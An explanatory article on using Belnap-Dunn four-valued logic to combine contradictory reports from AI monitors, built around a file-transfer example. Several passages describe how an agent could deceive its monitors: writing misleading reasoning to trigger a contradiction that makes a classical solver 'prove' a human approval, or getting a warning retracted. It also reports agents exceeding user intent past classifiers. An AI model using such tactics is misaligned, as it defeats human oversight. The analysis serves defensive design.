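# Belnap-Dunn four-valued logic for AI monitors that contradict one another

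## Why one contradiction lets classical logic prove anything

Belnap-Dunn logic is a formal system for reasoning from information that may be contradictory or incomplete. The American logicians Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and Belnap proposed it for computers that answer questions from a large store of data. Classical logic, the kind in most textbooks, treats every claim as either true or false. Belnap-Dunn logic instead gives each claim one of four values, depending on whether the computer's sources have reported only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or neither. A computer that uses this logic can store contradictory reports and still draw sensible conclusions from the rest of its data.

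People who oversee AI systems have a similar problem. An AI agent, a model that uses tools and carries out tasks by itself, can act faster than anyone can read what it is doing, so companies use other programs to monitor it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), such monitoring prevents harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or human review. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an arrangement in which separate AI models read transcripts of an agent's actions and flag those that look suspicious, and human reviewers decide how to respond. Some developers use several layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers ahead of the human responders: probes on the model's internal activations, a reviewing model, an investigating agent,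 and a further automated investigation.

A monitor is any program, model or person that reports on whether claims about an AI system's behaviour are true. A report is one monitor's statement that a given claim is true or that it is false. A monitor can also stay silent. When several monitors watch the same agent, two will eventually disagree about the same claim, as language models acting as judges often do, and the system must still act. How much Belnap-Dunn logic helps it do so, and how much it leaves to other methods, depends first on what goes wrong without that logic.

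### A file transfer and three monitors

Suppose an agent working inside a company asks to send a file to someone outside. Before the file leaves, the oversight system considers four claims:

- *a*: the recipient is authorised
- *d*: the file holds customer data
- *h*: a person approved
- *l*: logging was switched off

Monitor 1 reads the action log, Monitor 2 reads the agent's written reasoning, and Monitor 3 queries a database. They report as follows.

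| | *a* | *d* | *h* | *l* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 (action log) | true | true | silent | false |
| Monitor 2 (written reasoning) | false | silent | silent | false |
| Monitor 3 (database) | silent | true | silent | silent |

Two monitors agree that the file holds customer data, and two agree that logging stayed on, but the monitors disagree about *a*. Perhaps the log shows an address from the list of approved partners, while the agent wrote in its reasoning that this partner's contract had ended. Either monitor could be wrong, and we can't tell which from the table alone.

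No monitor reports on *h*. Gaps like this are common in practice. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent behaviour from existing security benchmarks and found that the recordings largely lacked approvals, timestamps and state changes.

### Four lines from a contradiction to any conclusion

In classical logic, a statement and its negation together entail every other statement. Logicians call this principle explosion, or *ex contradictione quodlibet* ("from a contradiction, anything"). The proof takes four lines. Let *q* be any statement.

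1. *a*. This is a premise, from Monitor 1.
2. *a* or *q*. This follows from line 1 by disjunction introduction: an "or" statement is true as soon as one of its parts is true.
3. not-*a*. This is a premise, from Monitor 2.
4. *q*. This follows from lines 2 and 3 by disjunctive syllogism: if at least one of two things holds, and it isn't this one, it must be the other.

The proof works for any statement *q*. Replacing *q* with *h* proves that a person approved the transfer, though no monitor reported anything of the kind, and replacing it with not-*h* proves that nobody did.

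Each rule seems reasonable on its own. People use disjunctive syllogism whenever they find one pocket empty and look for their keys in the other. The problem is that "*a* or *q*" was justified only by *a*, and line 4 rules out *a* while still relying on "*a* or *q*". This can't happen with consistent premises, because they never include both *a* and not-*a*.

The argument is often named after C. I. Lewis, a twentieth-century American logician, but it is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century, and adds that nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion. In the late fifteenth century, a school of logicians at Cologne rejected explosion by denying disjunctive syllogism. Explosion became standard only towards the end of the nineteenth century, when logic took its modern mathematical form.

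Sensible people don't reason like this. Someone who hears two colleagues disagree about a recipient doesn't conclude that the manager signed the form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* recounts a similar point about mathematics from Anderson and Belnap, the founders of relevant logic, who said a journal would reject out of hand a "proof" whose steps gave no reason to believe its conclusion. But a program designed to draw every classically valid inference will reach such conclusions unless somebody adds a requirement that the premises be relevant.

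The program does not have to find the four-line proof. A conclusion follows classically from some premises if no assignment of true and false makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. A solver, a program that searches for such assignments, tests whether *q* follows by adding not-*q* to the premises and looking for an assignment that makes all of them true. If it finds none, it answers yes.

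The file-transfer example has four claims, each true or false, so there are sixteen possible assignments. The reports that *d* is true and *l* is false leave four of them. Monitor 1's report that *a* is true leaves two, which differ only over *h*. The solver correctly returns no for both *h* and not-*h*, because each is false in one of the two remaining assignments. Adding Monitor 2's report that *a* is false rules out both assignments, so the premises are unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment makes them all true. A claim follows if no assignment makes the premises true and the claim false. That condition now holds for every claim, so the solver returns yes for *h*, for not-*h* and for any other claim.

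Whether the company's file is sent then depends on which check the programmer happened to write. If the surrounding code checks whether the transfer may go ahead, the result is yes and the file is sent, but if it checks whether the transfer must stop, the result is also yes and the file stays. This is also a security problem, because the agent writes the text that Monitor 2 reads. To get a proof that a person approved, the agent would only need to write something, on any subject, that made Monitor 2 contradict the log. It wouldn't need to forge an approval or persuade any monitor that one existed.

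### Which oversight systems are exposed

Most oversight systems in use can't fail in this way, because they deduce nothing. Take a vote on *a*. Monitor 1 votes yes, Monitor 2 votes no, Monitor 3 abstains, and the result is a tie. The designers need some rule for ties, but no tie about the recipient will ever produce an approval. The same goes for a threshold on scores. If one monitor rates the danger of an action at 0.9 and another at 0.2, a program can average the two and compare the result with a cut-off. It may get the answer wrong, but it will be wrong about that action only. (Votes on several connected claims can produce contradictions of their own, which is a separate difficulty.)

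Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a working system of this type. Auto mode lets Claude Code, the company's coding agent, carry out many actions without asking the user each time. A probe scans what the agent reads for planted instructions. A classifier, which is also a language model, checks the riskier actions before they happen. It starts with a fast yes-or-no filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model processes the same input again, reasoning step by step, and the second result is final.

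The fast filter and the slower look often disagree. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full procedure blocked 0.4%, so the slower look overturned about 95% of the filter's false alarms. These disagreements didn't cause an explosion because the procedure replaces one verdict with another and never puts both into a proof. But the full procedure also let through more dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17% of them, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. This is a serious weakness of judgement that a change of logic wouldn't fix.

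Explosion becomes possible when reports enter a system that reasons from them, such as a theorem prover, a knowledge base that answers queries by inference, or a rule engine with a classical solver inside. The term "rule engine" also covers simpler systems. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes the defences that ship with tool-using agents as mostly rule-based, and many rules of that sort only match a pattern and block an action. An engine that only checks a list of facts against if-then rules never derives "*a* or *q*", so it never reaches line 4. Given both reports about the recipient, it may fire the rule for authorised recipients and also the rule for unauthorised ones, which leaves it with two conflicting orders. That is a problem, but it affects only the rules that mention *a*.

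SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reports on GAVEL, a research project whose detectors look for patterns in a model's activations that correspond to small elements such as "create content" or "personal information". Its rules combine these elements into logical statements that identify, for example, a phishing attempt. Evaluating such a rule is harmless as long as each element gets a single verdict. The risk would come if two detectors disagreed about the same element and a classical prover took both verdicts as premises.

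Other systems do rely on proof. *Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. It turns its requirements into logical conditions, including that each tool call meets its preconditions and that every possible run of the plan obeys the policy. It then passes these conditions to Dafny, an automated verifier, which accepts a condition if it follows from the assumptions. If a designer gave Dafny the monitors' reports as assumptions, and two reports contradicted each other, every condition would follow and every plan would pass. Soteria doesn't use disagreeing monitors as its source, so this is a risk only if the method is extended to use them. It is hard to say how common proof-based systems will become. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls runtime monitoring the most technically mature group of methods for checking agents, but it credits static analysis and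 theorem proving with guarantees before deployment, which designers of high-stakes systems will want.

The obvious defence is to look for contradictions before answering anything. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a product that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. It uses formal logic to test a language model's answers against a company's policy, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains. If the premises or the policy rules contradict one another, the product returns the finding "IMPOSSIBLE" instead of answering yes to everything. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, this finding means that the product can make no statement about the claims. A monitor's report can contribute to this result if a designer enters it as a plain fact, because it is then a bare assertion, a statement without an if-then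 form that the system treats as always true. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that careless use of bare assertions can make some conditions logically impossible.

This defence makes explosion much less of a practical threat, because a competent engineer won't ship a system that approves every transfer as soon as two monitors disagree. But a system that stops at "IMPOSSIBLE" also fails to use the facts nobody disputes. The file holds customer data and logging stayed on, and either fact might be enough to decide what to do. Nor can consistency checks catch every contradiction. A solver will always find the contradiction among four simple claims, but no general algorithm can decide whether a set of statements in full first-order logic, which can express rules about all recipients and all files, is contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a logic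 without explosion is desirable for databases even where engineers remove every contradiction they find, so that hidden ones don't generate spurious answers.

### Paraconsistent logic, and what it does not assert

A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it, so that a statement and its negation do not together entail everything. The philosopher Miró Quesada coined the word in 1976. Many different logics meet this definition, including Belnap-Dunn logic. Unlike classical logic, they all allow a body of information to be inconsistent, meaning that it contains some statement and its negation, without being trivial, meaning that it contains every statement. Physicists treated Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom as inconsistent but not trivial. In the theory, electrons circled the nucleus without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which the theory also used, required them to radiate.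 Physicists still drew useful conclusions from the theory without inferring every statement from it.

Paraconsistency is a property of a rule for drawing conclusions, so accepting a paraconsistent logic doesn't require believing that any contradictions are true. That belief is called dialetheism, and its defenders usually point to sentences such as "this sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't and not true if it is. Dialetheists have good reason to want a paraconsistent logic, since otherwise one true contradiction would make everything true. A few philosophers have argued that accepting a paraconsistent logic also leads to dialetheism in the end.

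The modest reading of paraconsistency, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak paraconsistency, is enough for monitors. On this reading, contradictions come from error, classical logic would suffice in a world without errors, and a paraconsistent logic limits the damage. In the file-transfer example, one monitor reported *a* true and another reported it false, but the recipient is still either authorised or not. If the recipient may receive invoices but not customer data, the monitors were evaluating different claims, and the remedy is to split *a* into two.

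Blocking explosion is the easy part, since a logic in which nothing follows from anything would do it. In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski required that a logic for handling contradictions not make contradictory systems trivial, but also that it be rich enough for practical inference and have an intuitive justification. An oversight system needs practical inference at least as much as protection from explosion. It has to get from the reports to "the file holds customer data and logging stayed on", and then, through the company's rules, to a decision about the file. To block explosion, a logic also has to reject at least one rule used in the four-line proof. Belnap-Dunn logic keeps disjunction introduction and gives up disjunctive syllogism, even for claims that no two monitors have ever disagreed about.

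## How monitor reports are recorded as four values

An oversight system must store its monitors' reports before it can draw conclusions from them. The four values of Belnap-Dunn logic describe what such a store contains, although logicians had the values before they found this use for them. Omori and Wansing (2019), in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic*, trace the logic to Belnap's 1959 doctoral dissertation. The dissertation gave axioms for first-degree entailment, the part of relevant logic that covers inferences between statements built from "and", "or" and "not". The logician Timothy Smiley then pointed out that four values were enough to pick out the valid inferences, where an earlier method had used eight, but the four values still had no intuitive meaning.

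Classical logic makes every statement either true or false, and never both. In his 1966 dissertation, Dunn allowed a statement to be true, false, both, or neither, which gives one possibility for each subset of {true, false}. In two papers from 1977, Belnap treated these four subsets as values in their own right and described a machine that would need them.

Belnap proposed the logic for a question-answering computer whose sources are generally trustworthy but sometimes wrong. When two sources disagree, the computer may have no way to tell which one is wrong, so it keeps everything they report, including contradictions.

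Monitors fit this description fairly well, but Belnap had honest mistakes in mind. In the file-transfer example, the agent writes the text that Monitor 2 reads, and may write it to mislead.

| Value | Dunn's subset | Told true | Told false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True only | {true} | 1 | 0 |
| False only | {false} | 0 | 1 |
| Both | {true, false} | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | { } | 0 | 0 |

The values describe what the monitors reported, which may differ from the facts. In the file-transfer example, *d* has the value True only because two monitors reported that the file holds customer data and none reported otherwise. Both monitors could be wrong, perhaps because somebody mislabelled the file and the wrong label reached both the log and the database. Similarly, *h* has the value Neither because no monitor has reported whether a person approved, but there is still a fact about whether anyone did. In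 *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic*, Heinrich Wansing contrasts such "told values" with values understood metaphysically, as features of the world.

Logicians have disputed whether the four values describe someone's state of knowledge or only the information that has come in. Omori and Wansing point to an exchange on this question between Didier Dubois on one side and Wansing and Belnap on the other. The second reading is safer for a store of monitor reports, because a system can give *a* the value Both without believing anything about the recipient.

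### Two bits per claim

The system only has to store the last two columns of the table. Each claim gets two bits, "told true" and "told false", and both start at 0. A report that the claim is true sets the first bit to 1, and a report that it is false sets the second to 1. If a monitor makes no report, neither bit changes, and no report sets a bit back to 0. In Dunn's terms, the new value is the union of the old subset and the reported one.

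The three monitors in the file-transfer example make six reports. Here is the record after each, with "told true" as the left-hand bit:

| Report | *a* | *d* | *h* | *l* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| Monitor 1: *a* is true | 10 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| Monitor 1: *d* is true | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| Monitor 1: *l* is false | 10 | 10 | 00 | 01 |
| Monitor 2: *a* is false | 11 | 10 | 00 | 01 |
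| Monitor 2: *l* is false | 11 | 10 | 00 | 01 |
| Monitor 3: *d* is true | 11 | 10 | 00 | 01 |

At the end, *a* is Both, *d* is True only, *h* is Neither and *l* is False only. The fourth report introduces the contradiction by changing a single bit of *a*. The last two reports change nothing because they repeat what the system already has.

The six reports could arrive in any of 720 orders and the last row would be the same, because union ignores order and grouping, and adding an element to a set twice has the same effect as adding it once. So it doesn't matter if a probe finishes in milliseconds while an investigating agent takes minutes, or if a network delivers a message twice, and two servers that each hold part of the record can combine their parts by taking the union. The drawback is that the second report about *d* doesn't change the record, so the record is the same whether monitors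 disagree one to one or ten to one.

It still matters when the system reads the record. If it decided just after Monitor 1's three reports, when *a* is True only, the record would show an authorised recipient and no sign of a dispute. The designers have to choose how long to wait for slower monitors, and the four values don't help with that choice.

We can arrange the values by how much the monitors have reported:

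```
             Both
            /    \
    True only    False only
            \    /
            Neither
```

This is the information order, which Belnap called the approximation lattice. One value is below another if its subset is contained in the other's, so Neither is at the bottom and Both is at the top, while True only and False only are not comparable. Reports can only move a claim upwards, and a claim can move at most twice, however many reports come in. Both is at the top because it contains the most reports, which doesn't make it the most useful value to have. (A separate order ranks the values by truth, and the rules for "and" and "or" come from that one.)

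Because claims only move upwards, no later report can hide an earlier one. Suppose logging was switched off and Monitor 1 reports it. If the agent then fools Monitor 2 into reporting that logging stayed on, *l* becomes Both, and the warning is still visible. But one false report is also enough to make a settled claim permanently disputed.

### Other ways to collect reports

Accepting every report is a choice, and designers could collect reports differently. Avron, Ben-Naim and Konikowska, in *Processing Information from a Set of Sources*, set out several strategies. Belnap's is the one they call existential: the system accepts a claim as true if at least one source reports it true, and as false if at least one reports it false. A universal strategy accepts a verdict only if all the sources give it. Under unanimous voting, all the sources that answer have to agree, and silent ones don't count.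 Applied to the three monitors, the strategies give quite different records:

| Strategy | *a* | *d* | *h* | *l* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | Both | True only | Neither | False only |
| Universal | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Unanimous voting | Neither | True only | Neither | False only |

The universal strategy is useless here because every claim has at least one silent monitor. Unanimous voting never produces a contradiction, but it gives *a* and *h* the same value, even though the monitors disagree about the recipient and have reported nothing about approval. Of the three strategies, only the existential one gives the two claims different values. They need different values because someone has to compare the log with the partner's contract to settle *a*, but has to find out whether anyone approved to settle *h*.

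It is also the most credulous strategy. The logician Melvin Fitting, in *Kleene's Logic, Generalized*, calls the operation that combines information this way "gullability", since it accepts what both sides contribute even when they conflict. His consensus operation keeps only what the two sides agree on, which for Monitors 1 and 2 on the recipient is nothing. Designers who find the existential strategy too credulous can apply it only to a preferred set of sources for each claim, as Avron and colleagues also suggest. If they use only the log for questions about recipients, *a* becomes True only. This removes the contradiction because the designers have decided beforehand to ignore Monitor 2's reports about recipients, and that decision may or may not be right.

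### Silence, denial and reports that only seem to conflict

The two-bit scheme works only if the monitors report on simple claims, meaning claims that contain no "and", "or" or "not". The system can store a report that the recipient is not authorised as a report that *a* is false. But a report that "either a person approved or logging was off", from a monitor that can't tell which, can't be stored in the two bits of *h* or of *l*. Avron and colleagues show that the existential strategy yields exactly Belnap-Dunn logic when sources report only on simple claims, and that a different logic is needed when sources can also report on compound ones.

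Monitors must also distinguish not reporting a claim true from reporting it false. In classical logic a claim that isn't true is false, and programmers often carry over that assumption. The four-valued record keeps "true" and "false" reports independent, so a claim can have either, both or neither. For example, no monitor has reported *h* true or false, while *a* has been reported both true and false.

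A lack of evidence for a claim is easily mistaken for evidence that the claim is false. If Monitor 3 searches the database for an approval and finds no entry, it has good grounds to report that *h* is false only if company rules require every approval to be entered there and people follow them. If managers sometimes approve transfers by telephone, the monitor should report nothing. A program that stores approval in a field that defaults to "false" treats the missing entry as a denial of *h* without anybody noticing, and so does a prompt that allows a language model to answer only yes or no. If a monitor crashes, the system receives nothing from it, and the claim may stay at Neither as if the monitor had searched and found no evidence.

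The last requirement is that both reports concern the same claim at the same time. The word "authorised" can easily break this requirement. Monitor 1 may check the list of approved partners, while Monitor 2 checks the partner's contract, which has ended. If the company never took the address off the list, both reports are correct, but *a* is still recorded as Both because the monitors use "authorised" in different senses.

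The same can happen when monitors read records from different times. Suppose Monitor 1 reads a log entry from 14:00, when the partner was still on the list. An administrator removes the partner at 14:01, the agent mentions the removal in its written reasoning at 14:02, and Monitor 2 reads that reasoning. Again *a* is Both, and no monitor has made a mistake.

The philosopher David Lewis thought that ambiguity of this sort was a good reason to use such logics. In *Logic for Equivocators* he treats an ambiguous sentence as both true and false when it is true on one reading and false on another. The two principles that fail under this treatment are explosion and disjunctive syllogism, the ones at issue in the four-line proof. So a system that uses Belnap-Dunn logic avoids explosion even when a conflict is merely verbal. But it still treats the verbal conflict as a real one, and may send a reviewer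 to investigate a disagreement that never existed.

Designers can prevent many false conflicts by writing narrower claims. They could replace *a* with "the address is on the approved list when the file is sent" and "the partner has a valid contract when the file is sent". The two monitors then report on separate claims, and a company rule can require both. But if every claim includes the exact second and method of observation, no two monitors will ever report on the same claim, and real conflicts will disappear from the record along with the false ones. Monitor 1's reading at 14:00 should still count as evidence at 14:02 unless there is reason to think the list has changed. How long an observation stays reliable depends on the subject. A list of partners may stay the same for months, while the logging switch can flip between two actions.

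### Corrections

Suppose Monitor 2 finds that it read the wrong partner's contract, and now reports that *a* is true. The record doesn't change, because Monitor 2's first report set "told false" to 1 and nothing sets it back. *a* therefore stays Both, even though no monitor still reports that it is false. A single monitor can also produce a contradiction this way, by correcting its own report.

To handle corrections and withdrawals, the system has to keep each report, with the monitor's name and the time, and work out the two bits from the reports still in force. Simply clearing a bit when a monitor withdraws its report can delete too much, because one bit can't show how many monitors set it. For example, Monitors 1 and 2 both reported that *l* is false. If Monitor 2 withdraws its report and the system clears "told false", *l* becomes Neither, even though Monitor 1's report is still in force.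 A simple rule would count only each monitor's latest report on a claim. Under that rule, Monitor 2's correction changes *a* to True only, and its withdrawal leaves *l* as False only.

The order of reports now matters again. If a network delay delivers Monitor 2's first report after its correction, a system that orders reports by arrival time will restore the mistake. Timestamps from the monitors solve this problem if each monitor's clock is reliable.

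Retraction also gives the agent a way to get a warning removed. It could write in its reasoning that it has checked again and the contract was renewed after all. If this leads Monitor 2 to withdraw its report, *a* becomes True only and no dispute remains on record. In a system that can only add reports, *a* would stay at Both. A designer who allows retraction would be wise to require better evidence than the agent's own text before a warning is withdrawn.

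By the time a monitor withdraws a report, the system may already have drawn conclusions from it. Stuart Shapiro's *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* surveys reasoning programs that can trace such conclusions using proof rules from relevant logic. These programs attach an "origin set" to every statement they derive, listing the assumptions actually used in the derivation. If Monitor 2 withdraws its report about the recipient, the system can find every conclusion whose origin set contains that report and remove those with no other support. Origin sets also show which reports produced a contradiction.

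### When a monitor itself answers "both"

Belnap's procedure assumes that each source reports true, false, or nothing. A language model that finds evidence on both sides may answer "both". The system can store that answer by setting both bits, as if two monitors had disagreed.

This becomes less satisfactory when the monitor is a whole oversight system with a four-valued record of its own. Suppose the company runs one such system in its northern office and another in its southern office, and both send their values to a central server. For *a*, North sends True only and South sends Both. The server could take the union of the two subsets, which gives Both, but this loses the fact that none of North's monitors reported *a* false. In *Some Useful 16-Valued Logics*, Shramko and Wansing (2005) discuss an argument that the union is enough, because the combination would mean "true, and also true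 and false", and repeating "true" adds no information. They reply that the first value means true *only*.

To keep it, the server has to store the set of values it received, here {True only, Both}. A set of four values has sixteen subsets, so the server needs sixteen values. Ten of them would collapse into Both if the server merged the bits, including these:

| North sends | South sends | The server stores | After merging |
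|---|---|---|---|
| True only | False only | {True only, False only} | Both |
| Both | Both | {Both} | Both |
| True only | Both | {True only, Both} | Both |
| Neither | Both | {Neither, Both} | Both |

An investigator would want to know which row applies. In the first, neither office has a conflict among its own monitors, so the offices may be using different lists of partners. In the second, each office's own monitors conflict, which suggests that the problem is in the case itself. The sixteen values also distinguish receiving no message from receiving Neither, which the two-bit record stores the same way. If no office has sent anything about *h*, the server stores the empty set, but if an office has sent Neither, the server stores {Neither}, which shows that the office is working and has no report to pass on.

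Shramko and Wansing proved that using sixteen values doesn't require new rules of inference. They rank the values by truth, looking only at which members of each set contain "true", and define "and", "or" and "not" from that ranking. One statement follows from another if it always ranks at least as high. The valid inferences are exactly those of first-degree entailment, the same as with four values. A second ranking, by falsity, has its own versions of the three words and gives the same logic. These results apply to each vocabulary separately. A language that combines the two is harder to handle, and Shramko and Wansing give axioms for only part of its logic.

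If the server passed its own values to a higher computer, that computer would need 2¹⁶, or 65,536, values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices*, the logic remains first-degree entailment however many levels there are. A company can therefore put one oversight system on top of another without changing its rules of inference. It can also avoid the extra values by having the offices forward their monitors' original reports, with names and times, so that the central server sets the two bits itself.

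## How conclusions are drawn from contradictory reports

The record holds a value for each simple claim, but a company's conditions for releasing a file usually combine several claims. For example, no monitor reported the combined claim "the file holds customer data and logging stayed on". Belnap-Dunn logic computes its value from the values of *d* and *l*, using fixed rules for "not", "and" and "or".

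### The truth order and the tables

The rules for "and" and "or" come from ranking the four values by truth:

```
           True only
           /       \
        Both      Neither
           \       /
          False only
```

This is the truth order. A value is higher if it has a report of truth that the other lacks, or lacks a report of falsity that the other has. Both and Neither are not comparable, because Both has more support but also more opposition. The value of "*A* and *B*" is the highest value that is no higher than either part, and the value of "*A* or *B*" is the lowest value that is no lower than either part. That gives these tables:

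| and | True only | Both | Neither | False only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True only** | True only | Both | Neither | False only |
| **Both** | Both | Both | False only | False only |
| **Neither** | Neither | False only | Neither | False only |
| **False only** | False only | False only | False only | False only |

| or | True only | Both | Neither | False only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True only** | True only | True only | True only | True only |
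| **Both** | True only | Both | True only | Both |
| **Neither** | True only | True only | Neither | Neither |
| **False only** | True only | Both | Neither | False only |

"Not" changes True only to False only and False only to True only, and it leaves Both and Neither unchanged. If monitors have reported a claim as both true and false, they have also reported its negation as both true and false.

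A program doesn't need to store the tables, because it can compute the same results from the two bits. The logician Restall (2017), in *First Degree Entailment, Symmetry and Paradox*, gives the rules in this form. They are the classical rules, except that truth and falsity each get their own condition:

| Compound | "Told true" is 1 if | "Told false" is 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| not-*A* | *A* is told false | *A* is told true |
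| *A* and *B* | both parts are told true | at least one part is told false |
| *A* or *B* | at least one part is told true | both parts are told false |

Negation swaps a statement's told-true and told-false bits. Conjunction takes the "and" of the told-true bits and the "or" of the told-false bits. Disjunction takes the "or" of the told-true bits and the "and" of the told-false bits.

In the file-transfer example *a* is 11, *d* is 10, *h* is 00 and *l* is 01. To evaluate "*d* and not-*l*", the program swaps the bits of *l* to get 10 and combines them with the 10 of *d*, which gives 10, or True only. Here are some other compounds:

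| Compound claim | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* and not-*l* | 10 | True only |
| *a* and *d* | 11 | Both |
| *a* or *d* | 10 | True only |
| *a* and *l* | 01 | False only |
| *a* or *h* | 10 | True only |
| *a* and *h* | 01 | False only |
| *h* or not-*h* | 00 | Neither |

The dispute about the recipient makes "*a* and *d*" disputed too, but "*a* or *d*" is True because the reports about customer data are undisputed. "*a* and *l*" is False only because the monitors agree that *l* is false. The results for *a* combined with *h* look odd, since a disputed claim and an unreported one produce a plain True or False, and critics of the tables have emphasized this.

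### What follows from what

Evaluation gives the value of a claim on one record. Belnap also wanted rules for "generating what it implicitly knows from what it explicitly knows", as D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas quote him in *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites*. Such rules require a definition of which claims follow from which, regardless of what the record contains.

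A claim is at least true if its value is True only or Both, that is, if its told-true bit is 1. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is at least true on every possible record where all the premises are. Logicians call True only and Both the designated values, meaning the values a valid inference must preserve.

To refute explosion, we need one record on which *a* and not-*a* are both at least true and *q* is not. Let *a* be Both and *q* be False only. The four lines of the classical proof then have these values:

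| Line | Claim | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | Both |
| 2 | *a* or *q* | Both |
| 3 | not-*a* | Both |
| 4 | *q* | False only |

Every line before line 4 is at least true, so the faulty step is disjunctive syllogism. That rule works only if a report that *a* is false cancels the report that *a* is true, which it doesn't. In an essay in the volume edited by Omori and Wansing, Dunn recalls presenting the proof to a class. He told the students that one of the two claims was true and that it wasn't the first. A student called out that it was the first, and told him to look again at his assumption. Dunn thought the student was right.

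The proof of an approval also fails on the company's own record. With *h* in place of *q*, "*a* or *h*" is True only and not-*a* is Both, but *h* is Neither. The agent from the file-transfer example can therefore no longer get an approval by making Monitor 2 contradict the log.

Belnap originally defined entailment by the truth order, so that *A* entails *B* if the value of *B* is always equal to or higher than the value of *A*. Zaitsev and Shramko proved in *Логическое следование и выделенные значения* ("Logical entailment and designated values") that this agrees with the simpler definition, which requires only that *B* be told true whenever *A* is, even though Belnap's also requires that *A* be told false whenever *B* is. A symmetry that Restall describes shows why. If Both and Neither are exchanged for every simple claim in a record, a compound claim is told true on the new record exactly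 when it wasn't told false on the old one. So if *B* is told false and *A* isn't on some record, then *A* is told true and *B* isn't on the exchanged record, and *A* doesn't entail *B* by the simpler definition either.

### What survives and what is lost

Most of the familiar rules for "and", "or" and "not" remain valid:

| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Conjunction | from *A* and *B* separately, infer "*A* and *B*", and the reverse |
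| Disjunction | from *A*, infer "*A* or *B*" |
| Proof by cases | if *A* entails *C* and *B* entails *C*, then "*A* or *B*" entails *C* |
| Distribution | exchange "*A* and (*B* or *C*)" for "(*A* and *B*) or (*A* and *C*)" |
| De Morgan | exchange "not (*A* and *B*)" for "not-*A* or not-*B*", and "not (*A* or *B*)" for "not-*A* and not-*B*" |
| Double negation | exchange "not not-*A*" for *A* |
| Contraposition | if *A* entails *B*, then not-*B* entails not-*A* |

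The conjunction rule is somewhat questionable because it lets us infer "*a* and not-*a*" from *a* and not-*a*, even though no single monitor has reported that contradiction. *Reasoning with Inconsistent Information*, a thesis on extensions of the logic, observes that people don't draw this conclusion when two sources disagree.

A tautology is a claim that classical logic makes true whatever the facts are, such as "*h* or not-*h*". Belnap-Dunn logic loses every tautology, because no claim built from "and", "or" and "not" is at least true on every record. On an empty record all the bits are 0, and combining zeros with these operations gives only zeros.

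This can affect ordinary queries. Suppose a compliance program sorts files with customer data into those that a person approved and those that nobody approved, and searches for "(*d* and *h*) or (*d* and not-*h*)". In classical logic, this query is equivalent to *d*. In the file-transfer example, *d* is True only, but the longer query evaluates to Neither, so the search misses the file. The programmer has to search for *d* directly or add a third group for files whose approval no monitor has reported on.

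Losing disjunctive syllogism does little harm while the system only reads its own record. The system marks "*A* or *B*" as told true only when at least one of the two is told true, so if *B* is not, *A* must be, and the rule would only recover what the system had already stored. The loss matters when an "or" statement comes from another source, such as a company register. Suppose the register lists the recipient as a contractor and states that every contractor is a supplier or a client and that no contractor is a client. It follows in classical logic that the recipient is a supplier. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko (2026), in *Queries With Exact Truth Values on Concept and Role Atoms*, give an example of this form and show that the conclusion doesn't follow in four-valued logic, even though the data are consistent. This is because entailment must also hold in cases where the recipient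 is both a client and not a client, and in those cases the recipient need not be a supplier.

Some logicians have proposed a stronger "or" that restores the rule, but Bienvenu and colleagues point out that *A* then no longer entails "*A* or *B*".

### How far a contradiction can spread

In Belnap-Dunn logic, a conclusion must share at least one simple claim with its premises. This is called the variable-sharing property. Suppose they shared none. We could then give every simple claim in the premises the value Both and every one in the conclusion the value Neither. Combining Boths only gives Both, and combining Neithers only gives Neither, so the premises would be at least true and the conclusion would not, making the inference invalid.

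A premise must share a claim with any conclusion it entails, but sharing one isn't enough, since *a* doesn't entail not-*a*. Omori and Wansing's survey (2017) describes an exact test, which rewrites the premise as "and" groups joined by "or", and the conclusion as "or" groups joined by "and". The premise entails the conclusion exactly when every premise group shares a simple claim with every conclusion group, negated in both or in neither. For example, "*d* and (*a* or *l*)" becomes "(*d* and *a*) or (*d* and *l*)". This entails "*d* or *h*", a single "or" group, because both "and" groups contain *d*.

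An alternative to Belnap-Dunn logic is to keep classical logic but discard any inference whose premise and conclusion share no variable. *The (Greatest) Fragment of Classical Logic that Respects the Variable-Sharing Principle* (Szmuc, 2021) examines the resulting system, which has the serious defect that its valid steps can't safely be chained. Classically, "*a* and not-*a*" entails "*a* and *h*", and the system allows this inference because both sides contain *a*. It also allows the inference from "*a* and *h*" to *h*, because both contain *h*. A program that takes these two steps in turn concludes that a person approved, although the system excludes the direct inference from "*a* and not-*a*" to *h*. Belnap-Dunn logic excludes the first step, and its valid inferences can safely be chained.

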